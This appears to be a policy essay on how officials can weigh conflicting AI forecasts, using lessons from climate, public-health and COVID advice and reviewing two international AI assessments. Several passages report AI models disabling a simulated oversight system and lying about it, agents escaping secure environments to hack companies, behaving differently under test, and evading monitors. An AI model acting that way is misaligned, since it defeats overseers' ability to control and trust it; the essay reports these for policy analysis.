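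Several AI bodies have already taken the IPCC as a model, and much of its reporting practice would suit them. Authors can rate evidence and agreement separately, explain each rating, print numbers beside words such as "likely", record dissent in an annex, and describe unlikely disasters outside the main range. They can also copy the IPCC's emissions scenarios, which separate what governments might choose from what would follow. An AI report could give one forecast that assumes governments limit computing power and another that assumes they don't. Such scenarios need care. Oppenheimer and his colleagues noted that the IPCC's older ones never covered the full range of plausible emissions.

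They also suggested a faster format, in which small, perhaps competing, teams write short reports on particular risks, and full assessments appear no more than once a decade. AI changes so quickly that officials would probably have to rely mainly on the short reports. A government could, for example, ask two teams with opposing views to report on automated AI research within three months. The faster format would lose some of the authority that comes from every country agreeing to every line.

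The scientific basis of climate assessments is harder to copy. Climate models start from laws of physics, such as the conservation of energy, and researchers can test them against temperature records since about 1850 and ice cores that go back hundreds of thousands of years. No comparable law connects computing power to unemployment or loss of control. METR's record of task lengths covers only a few years, and tests stop measuring progress once AI systems have mastered them. A team that wanted to give less weight to "hot" models of AI progress would have few past results to check them against, and its judgment of whether a model was too hot or too cold might reverse from one year to the next.

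Much climate data also comes from satellites and weather stations that public agencies run, and other researchers can usually inspect it. But the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research belongs to a few companies with a stake in the answer. If they kept their records private, an AI panel could follow every IPCC procedure and still have to report "limited evidence" for the claim that matters most to the official's testing budget.

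## What does public health advice show about models that conflict?

Public health bodies have had unusual practice at rating weak evidence and combining models that disagree, because they can often check forecasts quickly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, forecasters who disagreed about next week's deaths had an answer within days, while climate scientists may wait decades to learn which of two models was right. A public inquiry has also examined how British ministers used the advice they received.

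### Rating the evidence and the advice separately

Many medical guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A panel takes one question at a time, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and rates all the evidence on it together. *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, a protocol for dietary guidelines, defines the four ratings. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a 2026 review, gives the standard wording for each.

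| Rating | How the true effect compares with the estimate | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | Very confident that it is close | "reduces" |
| Moderate | Probably close, but could be substantially different | "probably reduces" |
| Low | May be substantially different | "may reduce" |
| Very low | Probably substantially different | "very uncertain" |

The first rating depends on the type of study. Randomised trials start at high, and studies that only observe people start at low. According to *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on children's allergies, the panel then lowers the rating by one level for a serious problem of any of these kinds, or by two for a very serious one:

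- **Risk of bias:** the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the result.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies give different answers.
- **Indirectness:** the studies looked at different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in the question.
- **Imprecision:** the range around the estimate is too wide.
- **Publication bias:** studies with unwelcome results are probably missing.

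The panel can raise the rating of observational studies if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the remaining flaws probably made the effect look smaller than it is.

Suppose a panel rated the claim that AI will cut clerical jobs by a tenth by 2032. The rating starts at high because the best-designed evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which AI helped people write or answer customers faster. But those experiments measured time saved on set tasks with early models, while the claim is about jobs several years from now. This very serious indirectness reduces the rating to low. Employment records from the US and Denmark conflict on whether AI caused job losses among young workers, and this inconsistency reduces it to very low.

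METR's trend in task length would start with a rating of low and probably fall to very low, because the test tasks are tidier than real work. A panel could argue for raising the rating again because the growth is so large. Estimates of extinction risk would also be rated very low, since no study has observed the outcome.

The official's three briefs would therefore get about the same rating, which wouldn't help her choose between them. The reasons for a rating are more useful. For example, "Very low, because the experiments measured tasks and not jobs" suggests which study to fund next. GRADE was designed for the effects of treatments, so using it for forecasts goes beyond its original purpose. The NutriRECS protocol also acknowledges that the boundaries between levels are partly arbitrary even in medicine.

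GRADE's most useful idea for AI policy is that a panel judges the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of the evidence. The panel also considers how serious the problem is, the benefits and harms of acting, what people value, the cost, and whether the plan is fair and feasible. *Chemoprophylaxis, diagnosis, treatments, and discharge management of COVID-19*, a clinical guideline, has a category for strong recommendations based on low or very low-quality evidence when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms. A rule that AI companies must report serious incidents might qualify, because it would cost little even if the risk turned out to be small. A ban on training larger models would be a very expensive mistake if the risk is small, so the same evidence might support only a weak recommendation for it, or a recommendation against it.

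A panel that already favours a policy can also abuse this freedom by declaring the policy's benefits clear. The choice of members therefore matters a great deal, which is one reason the US health secretary's replacement of the entire vaccine advisory committee in 2025 was contentious.

### Dozens of models in one format

By spring 2020 many research groups were publishing COVID forecasts, and officials had no easy way to compare them. In April the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week, teams predicted reported deaths one to four weeks ahead for each state and the whole country, giving a middle estimate and ranges around it. The hub stored the predictions, combined them into one forecast and later scored them all. The CDC used the combined forecast in its public statements.

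Teams score better with narrower ranges but are penalized heavily when the outcome falls outside them. For a single 95% range, the usual score is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. Suppose one team predicts 900 to 1,100 deaths in a state and another predicts 600 to 1,600. If 1,050 people die, the first team scores 200 and the second 1,000. If 1,200 die, the first team scores 200 + 40 × 100, or 4,200, and the second still scores 1,000. The hub's measure is a weighted average over several ranges and the middle estimate.

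In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks and compared each with a baseline forecast that next week's deaths would equal last week's.

| Model | Error compared with the baseline | How often its 95% ranges held the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model | 0.63 | 93% |
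| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Most overconfident model | 1.37 | 31% |
| Least accurate model | 3.17 | 87% |

The combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline. It was only slightly better than the best single model, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which model that would be, and the rankings changed from one wave to the next. For a given state and week, the combined forecast ranked first less often than any other model, but it was in the top half more than three-quarters of the time, which was true of no single model. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline. Extra data didn't guarantee accuracy, since three of the seven best single models used only counts of cases, hospital patients and deaths.

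All the models tended to fail when officials most needed them, predicting too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the combined forecast's 95% ranges. Errors were about 76% larger at four weeks than at one week. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, errors at 20 weeks were about three to four times as large as at one week. Combining models cancels errors that differ between them, but if every model predicts too few deaths, the combination will too.

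Nearly all forecasters in the 2022 tournament made a similar mistake about AI by expecting slower progress on benchmarks than occurred. If AI progress speeds up again, a combined forecast will probably be late to show it. An official can treat the combined forecast as the best single figure for an ordinary year and still set money aside for a sudden change.

### Asking several teams "what if?"

A forecast of what will happen is little help to someone choosing between policies. In December 2020, another group of researchers started the Scenario Modeling Hub to estimate what would happen under stated conditions. For each round, health officials helped choose two uncertainties or policies and two levels of each, which made four scenarios. For example, a variant might be more or less contagious, and regulators might or might not approve vaccines for children. Four to nine teams then used their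 own models to project all four scenarios three months to a year ahead.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, judged the scenarios and the models separately. If a scenario assumes that 80% of people are vaccinated and only 60% are, the projection can be wrong even if the model is good. So they scored the models only on weeks when a scenario had stayed close to reality. For those weeks, individual models' 95% ranges typically contained about 40% of outcomes. The combined projection's ranges contained about 79%, so it was still overconfident, but much less so. The hub mostly combined the models by averaging their probabilities, because its organisers came to see the models as rival hypotheses and wanted to preserve the disagreement between them.

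The scenarios were harder to get right. In seven of the 14 published rounds, a new variant that none of the scenarios included took over, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The hub needed about five weeks to turn a set of scenarios into published results, and it cancelled one round because Omicron arrived before it could publish. In later rounds, the organisers made a new variant one of the two uncertainties.

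### What would an AI hub need?

Some of this already exists for AI. The LEAP panel makes forecasts every month, and Karger and colleagues gave economists and others the same three scenarios. A hub would add models with written assumptions, a combined forecast and regular scoring.

For the official's retraining budget, one uncertainty could be whether the length of tasks AI can manage keeps growing at its present rate or grows twice as fast. The other could be whether the government expands retraining. Economists at universities, AI companies and statistical agencies would each predict how many clerical workers will claim unemployment benefit in each state each month. The predictions would need a common format and a public archive, so that nobody could revise them afterwards. They would need a simple baseline, such as last year's figure, and a public agency that publishes outcomes quickly.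 Someone would have to pay the teams to keep taking part and write new scenarios when a new AI system makes the old ones obsolete.

The software is probably the easy part. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared tools for collecting, combining and scoring predictions, and suggests that the COVID hub could have started even earlier if it had had them.

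The harder problem is the small number of useful outcomes. Tracking 50 states monthly would give 600 outcomes a year, but one recession would move most of them together. In *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) had enough data on COVID deaths to weight models by their past performance, using Cooke's method. An AI hub might be able to do the same for job forecasts after several years. It could never score an estimate of extinction risk, but it could score predictions about earlier signs, such as whether testers will find a model that can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

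### How SAGE advised ministers

In the UK, most scientific advice on COVID reached decision-makers through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. Specialist sub-groups compared their members' work and reported to SAGE, which agreed on a single statement of the science. Its minutes went to officials across government, and Vallance and Whitty briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person.

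Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, thinks the system gave high-quality advice under great pressure. But in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), she finds weaknesses in how ministers asked for and used the advice, and in how SAGE reported it.

**Narrow questions.** The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) describes a committee on respiratory viruses with so many set tasks before the pandemic that its members had no time to consider the unexpected, including viruses other than influenza. During the pandemic, some of the government's questions were too detailed for the evidence and others were too vague. The government imposed a lockdown on 23 March 2020. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said his group had been slow to model lockdowns in detail early that month because he didn't know whether such radical measures were politically acceptable.

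According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), modelling shows that a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July. Nobody can check that figure, because it estimates what would have happened under a different policy. Many things caused the delay, but Edmunds' account shows the risk of asking AI specialists only about policies that already seem acceptable.

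The minutes presented one agreed view, left out minority opinions, and only occasionally gave a level of confidence. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling group, thought this gave ministers too few options. The agreed view could also be wrong. The BBC reported in November 2025 that Vallance had later admitted scientists were "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave.

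Some ministers could not question the advice they received because they did not understand the maths. Vallance wrote in his diary that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand" and struggled with doubling times. If infections double every three days, they grow fivefold in a week. If the length of task that AI can manage doubles every seven months, it grows more than threefold in a year. A minister who doesn't understand doubling times may therefore misjudge how soon a testing team's methods will be out of date.

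Like Johnson, other ministers struggled, and they often mistook scenarios for forecasts. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown, and newspapers and politicians then attacked the modellers when the worst case didn't happen. Ministers also kept saying they were "following the science", which hid that they were making the choices themselves.

SAGE did not cover economics, and the government set up no equivalent that did. In September 2020 a paper for the chancellor called a short lockdown "catastrophic" for the economy but did not analyse what would happen without one. The next month Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser at the time, later told the inquiry that nobody could have modelled the overall cost meaningfully, because too little was known about the virus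 and how people would behave. Epidemiologists faced much of the same uncertainty and still produced scenarios, so the uncertainty seems a better reason to give wide ranges than to give no estimate.

### The remedies and the advisers' replies

Hallett wants future minutes to state how confident the group is, what it is uncertain about and why. She also wants advisers to set out a menu of options, ministers to get basic training in modelling, and the Treasury to model what happens with and without a policy. Her formal recommendations include a register of openly recruited experts and prompt publication of scientific, economic and social advice. The earlier report also called for outside "red teams" of scientists, economists and others to challenge plans, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

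The advisers accepted some of the criticism. Whitty agreed that SAGE should have recorded high and low confidence from the start. He suggested that expert groups spend about 80% of their time on the government's questions and 20% on things it hasn't asked about. Jonathan Van-Tam, his deputy, disagreed because he thought a government committee should keep to its brief.

Whitty and Van-Tam defended SAGE's single agreed view. Whitty pointed out that he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed ministers, and that officials could watch SAGE's meetings. Hallett answers that this helped only the people who were there. Van-Tam argued that a prime minister who heard several opinions would just ask which expert to believe and then decide based on one person's view. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) adds that critics had misunderstood what SAGE meant by "consensus".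 Hallett concludes that the agreed view was effective on balance and worth a delay of at most two days.

Van-Tam's objection is probably right for a minister faced with a list of rival experts, but it is weaker against a central view given with a range, a level of confidence and a sentence on why some members disagree. This matters more for AI than it did for COVID, because AI forecasters often have no central view to report.

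Carl Heneghan, who put dissenting views to Johnson in 2020, thinks the inquiry was too gentle. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) complain that the inquiry never asked why advisers failed to challenge assumptions that turned out to be wrong.

The UK Government (2026) broadly accepts the recommendations. It will improve its existing register of experts but treats open calls for applicants as a longer-term ambition. It promises to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable but keeps the right to withhold advice that could cause harm.

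No body above SAGE brings all the evidence on a domestic threat together for ministers. Robert Harrison, who came to the COVID response from national security, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he was surprised to find no domestic equivalent of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which does this for foreign threats. Such a body could put forecasts of AI capability, jobs and risk side by side. But Harrison described the Committee's product as a single version of the evidence, so a body modelled on it would need the same care with minority views.

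An official without training can still ask whether scientists are answering the right questions. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for emergency planning, told the inquiry that he could never have overruled the scientists but could have asked them this, and he wishes he had.

### When two agencies seem to contradict each other

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classed the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer.

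Much of the contradiction comes from the difference between a hazard and a risk. A hazard is something that could cause harm under some conditions, while a risk also depends on how likely those conditions are and how much exposure people get. David Coggon, a professor of occupational medicine, told the Science Media Centre that IARC asks whether a chemical might cause cancer in at least some circumstances, while EFSA mainly asks whether a pesticide is safe enough when people use it as approved. IARC groups hazards by the strength of the evidence, not by how much harm they do, so tobacco and processed meat are both in the top group even though smoking is far more dangerous.

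This explanation is incomplete, though popular because it lets both agencies be right. EFSA's *Glyphosate* states that the chemical is unlikely to pose a carcinogenic *hazard*, so the agencies also disagreed about whether it is a hazard at all. According to EFSA (2015), this was partly because EFSA considered important studies that IARC had not, and partly because the two agencies read some of the same experiments differently. EFSA's reviewers found no significant increase in tumours in any of nine long-term rat studies, while IARC found significant effects in two.

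Evidence from people could support both readings. Portier (2016) discusses a large study of farm workers and others who used pesticides, in which exposed people had 1.1 times the usual rate of one blood cancer, with a range from 0.7 to 1.9. One reader may conclude that there is no effect, and another that the study was too small to rule out a near doubling. In a later EU review, one agency judged the hazard without considering exposure and EFSA judged the risk, which at least makes it clear which question each was answering.

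Reports on AI can conflict in the same way. Suppose a government institute finds that a model can plan a cyberattack when testers switch off its safeguards, while the company that made it calls the product low-risk. The institute has identified a hazard, and the company's claim is about risk, which depends on the safeguards working and on nobody stealing the model. An official can ask both of them how the model behaves with the safeguards on, how often people get past them, and who could use the model without them. If their answers still conflict, they really do disagree about the evidence. Her minister should then decide how much danger to accept while the dispute continues, because that is a value judgement, as Coggon notes of pesticides.

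## How do the existing assessments of AI handle disagreement?

The *International AI Safety Report* and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already review the evidence on AI for governments. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the first and co-chairs the second. The official has time to read the latest report from each before her deadline. She mainly needs them to show where experts disagree and why, since she can't easily work that out alone.

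### Who has the final word

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the UK asked for the Safety Report, and its second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. For this edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but Bengio and colleagues explain that these advisers gave "technical feedback only". Companies, charities and senior researchers also commented on the draft. The writing team of more than 30 people decided which comments to use, and Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the result. Governments can't hold up a sentence as they can at the IPCC, but because they haven't agreed to the text, a minister can more easily dismiss a sentence they dislike.

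The contributors don't all share Bengio's views. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, although the two have argued that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent any individual's opinion, so an official can't tell from the list of names who accepts which finding.

A yearly report turned out to be too slow, so in October and November 2025 the team published two shorter "Key Updates", one on AI capabilities and one on safeguards.

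The UN General Assembly created its panel in 2025. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts for three years, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve in a personal capacity and come from all five UN regional groups. They elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. By July they had produced the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The first comprehensive report will follow in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), which is probably too late for the January budget.

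The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists, but it covers all the disagreement among its own members with one disclaimer, which says that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that nobody has to endorse every point. If 36 members accepted a sentence about AI risk and four thought it alarmist, readers would see the same sentence as if all 40 had accepted it. IPCC editors must record significant differences in an annex, but the panel published no such annex.

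Neither the UN panel nor Bengio and colleagues use scales of confidence and likelihood like the IPCC's. The panel lists seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and productivity. Bengio and colleagues describe the gaps in the evidence topic by topic. Both methods show an official where evidence is limited, but not whether the authors would give a particular claim a 60% or a 95% chance of being true.

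### Four futures or one

Bengio and colleagues write that experts have not agreed on the most likely path for AI progress up to 2030. They present four OECD scenarios and treat all of them as plausible.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What would cause it | Past comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Larger training runs stop paying off, or investment falls | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
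| Progress slows | A useful assistant that struggles to learn new skills | Shortages of hardware, energy or data | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long digital tasks | Computing power and data keep growing | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work | Breakthroughs, and AI that helps to develop AI | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

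The scenarios have no probabilities, so the official can't turn them into a forecast. But each has a cause she can look for, which makes them more useful than a bare statement that experts disagree.

The first scenario has held up poorly because it assumes that rapid gains end soon after 2025. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025, when the best scores on the FrontierMath problems were around 25%. They cited a forecast with even odds of AI reaching 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems. In July 2026 the United Nations panel put the best FrontierMath score at 88%. Bengio and colleagues also projected that AI would manage software tasks of several hours by 2027 if the trend continued, and METR's three-hour result came in May 2026. An official who reads the report in December should update its numbers, even where its account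 of the dispute still holds.

The UN panel mostly describes one path for AI. It writes that progress has not slowed and may be accelerating, then sets out short-, medium- and long-term stages that end with self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology". It mentions shortages of energy and good data, but gives no dates for the stages and no scenario in which AI stops short of them. An official reading it would correctly learn that AI is improving quickly, but not that experts' dates for the later stages differ by decades.

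### Two readings of the jobs data

Both bodies admit they don't know how AI will affect employment. Bengio and colleagues write that economists "disagree on the magnitude of future impacts". The United Nations panel finds that existing studies don't yet support "a clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects".

Bengio and colleagues then explain the disagreement. Some economists assume that AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and others don't. They also differ on whether new kinds of work will appear. The official can ask whoever wrote her jobs brief what they assumed on each point. Bengio and colleagues add that studies of retraining have had mixed results, which matters for one of her three budget lines.

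The UN panel's most useful addition is its warning that most of the evidence concerns rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so it may not apply where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

The panel is less careful with data from Denmark. It contrasts a fall of about 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations with effects close to zero in Denmark, and treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different national institutions. But only the US figure is specific to young workers. Bengio and colleagues report no link between AI and overall employment in either country, and discuss the falls among young workers separately. Young Danish workers also saw a decline, so the contrast is weak evidence about institutions, though the panel's conclusion may still be right.

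The panel's growth figures also need checking, because it describes the same forecast in two different ways. It first cites a survey of economists whose median forecast is that AI will add 1.2% a year to total factor productivity by 2030. In a footnote, it gives the 1.2% as all growth in total factor productivity, which would include gains unrelated to AI. An official who copied the first version into a brief could greatly overstate what economists expect from AI.

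### Do experts dispute the risk of losing control?

The two bodies differ most on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They write that "expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly". The United Nations panel says that "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly" as AI systems gain more agency.

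Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think AI will never develop the abilities it would need to be dangerous, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others think even human extinction is plausible. These experts disagree about what AI will be able to do, whether it will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and how much access people will give it.

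A testing team could investigate all three. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what it had done. This is good evidence that the model can do these things, but weak evidence of how a model would behave in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems cannot yet cause a loss of control.

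The panel tells the official that the risk of losing control of AI is rising and that existing oversight can't manage it. Its passage on this risk leaves out the experts who find such scenarios implausible, and the panel doesn't list loss of control among the seven subjects it calls uncertain. It also doesn't define the term. Many sceptics could accept the panel's sentence if "losing control" includes a single agent that misbehaves until someone switches it off, but they would reject it if the term means what Bengio and colleagues mean.

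Neither body gives a probability of loss of control, so officials still need figures such as the 0.12% and 20% from the adversarial collaboration to see how far apart the camps are.

Both reports also predate some important evidence. In August, *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), described AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. These incidents were far less serious than the scenarios in the Safety Report. But in February Bengio and colleagues had found only rudimentary forms of the relevant abilities, in specific laboratory settings. An official should therefore no longer rely on that part of their assessment.

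### One assessment or two?

The two reports overlap too much for their agreement to count as separate confirmation. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel also cites the Safety Report for some of its main claims, including that officials face an "evidence dilemma" and that assurance about AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. For those claims, the official has one source, which a second group of experts found convincing.

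In 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to risks from the most advanced AI and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, partly to complement the UN panel's work. The two reports now overlap less, but readers could also object that a report defined by safety will make AI look more dangerous than a report on everything AI does. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the benefits only briefly. An official who wants to weigh them against the risks can turn to the UN panel's report, which describes, for example, how AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness.

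Both co-chairs of the panel also campaign on the subject they assess. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat". When the United Nations released the preliminary report, Ressa called the risks to "our species" too high. A sceptical minister may reasonably wonder whether people with such firm views can describe opposing views fairly.

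Bengio's opinions alone can't explain why the Safety Report includes the sceptics' case on loss of control and the UN panel's passage omits it. He has more control over the Safety Report, where he has the final word, than over the UN panel, where he shares the leadership with Ressa and needs the broad agreement of 39 other members. Haste may have contributed to the omission, since the panel had only three months.

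The UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest over the AI panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026).

Some critics think the panel is too alarmed, but Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. He worries that policies based on the definition will overlook them too. He concedes that the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment, so his complaint is about emphasis. But definitions matter because governments copy them into laws.

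The US government is largely absent from both projects. It voted against the panel's members and, unlike China, is not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the Safety Report. This is a serious gap, because the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and its government is best placed to demand records from the leading companies. American scientists and firms do take part. Two of the panel's members are listed under the United States, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the Safety Report.

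Tony Oweke once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that a body like the panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and loses authority if it neglects either. The 117 votes gave the panel considerable political legitimacy, but its treatment of loss of control suggests that it still needs to strengthen its scientific credibility.

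Neither body recommends policies, which can frustrate an official who has to choose one. The usual defence is that governments with different values can then share the same evidence. Bengio and colleagues mostly keep to this rule, but the UN panel is less strict. It calls AI agents "a step change that demands action" and describes a UN-based platform as a "promising option" for talks between governments, companies and scientists. The platform may be a good idea, but an official should notice that a UN panel is suggesting a larger role for the UN.

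### Should a research conference form the consensus?

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) writes that many researchers produce evidence about AI and the Safety Report brings it together, but he knows of no process by which scientists work out what they can jointly conclude from it. He thinks this missing step is important. He defines consensus as general agreement among experts that rests on rigorous evidence built up over time. A review can report such agreement where it exists, but doesn't create it.

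Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to take this on. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and he thinks the conference's openness and reputation would make researchers and governments trust the result. He would have participants reach conclusions through repeated discussion instead of voting, as the IPCC does.

He thinks the Safety Report's team should not add this to its work, which already takes more than a hundred people many months. He also rules out the international AI summits as too political. At the 2023 summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". At the 2025 summit, her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

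Bommasani wrote most of this before the UN panel existed, and feared that President Trump's remarks to the UN in September 2025 might endanger it. The panel has survived, but it only partly fills the gap he describes, because broad agreement on a text among forty people is not evidence that thousands of researchers agree.

Bommasani responds to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that they don't have to agree on everything, and that a good process would make room for debate and uncertainty. He admits that the conference depends heavily on industry money, but thinks it could handle this in much the same way it handles conflicts of interest when it reviews papers.

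His proposal also relies on the wrong experts for many of an official's questions. NeurIPS researchers know how to build and test AI models, but most of them would be working outside their field on questions about unemployment or the pace of adoption. A consensus among them on those questions could carry more authority than it deserved.

The conference would be more useful on narrow technical questions. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that penalising models for evading oversight can lead them to produce outputs that evade monitoring instead. If researchers could agree on how strong that evidence is, officials would know whether to worry about companies that train their models this way. Even on such questions, the omission of some ice loss from the IPCC's 2007 sea level range is a reason to also publish what the researchers could not agree on.

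### Governments that run their own tests

Reviewers can only assess existing studies, but a few governments now produce evidence themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, which also supplies staff to the Safety Report's secretariat, has tested AI models on the tasks they would need to do to copy themselves to new computers. Bengio and colleagues include its 2025 results for two models, which did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on other tasks. Self-copying is part of the question whose answer both sceptical and concerned forecasters said would change their minds, so a test like this can address their dispute more directly than another survey of opinion.

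Such results go out of date quickly. The two models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and both companies had released newer ones by the time the Safety Report appeared. Models can also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently. In early December 2026, an item on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page reported that OpenAI sees this increasingly often in its newer models. It also reported that the UK institute had warned policymakers that monitoring methods are not keeping pace with the models.

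Government testers also depend on companies for access. The United Nations panel writes that these testers mainly receive the test data developers choose to share.

The US government has sometimes had access to AI models before the public. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed before the public launch on 9 July. It also reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but decided not to publish it. Government officials may therefore have better evidence than either international report contains, but outsiders can't check what the tests measure.

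If the official funds a testing team, she could require it to publish its methods and results, except for details that would help an attacker. Reviewers could then compare its findings with those of other institutes.

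## How can advice stay independent of companies and of any one camp?

A government testing team can publish everything it finds and still depend on companies for the models it tests. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains that this field is unusual because technology companies control the data researchers need, which they also generate, pay for much of the research, and would be bound by new rules. An official who refuses to listen to the companies loses that evidence, but accepting their interpretation of it would in effect let them decide the advice.

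### Do interests change findings?

The best evidence on company-funded research comes from medicine, where companies and independent researchers test the same kinds of product. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviews 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to do so. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

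The companies' trials did as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the drug. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Officials whose staff check only a company's methods could miss this, so they should also read the results before the conclusion and ask what the company chose to compare its product with.

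Mixed funding may help a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those that also had other funders. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary trials, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a drug that works.

Company-funded research doesn't always favour the company's product. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that 47% of company-sponsored animal studies had favourable results, compared with 72% of the others, though there were too few studies to rule out chance. One possible reason is that a company uses animal studies to decide whether to pay for human trials, so it loses money if it overestimates a drug. If so,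 the records that an AI company's managers use to plan spending may be more reliable than the figures in its announcements, and an official should ask for those records.

Companies can also influence a field by funding research on some questions and not others. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals. In about half, at least one author had recently worked for, taken money from or collaborated with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. These ties were common in research on why people share false news and rare in research on how the platforms themselves affect behaviour. This pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users, but the study can't show that the ties caused it. Papers with ties also got about twice as much attention.

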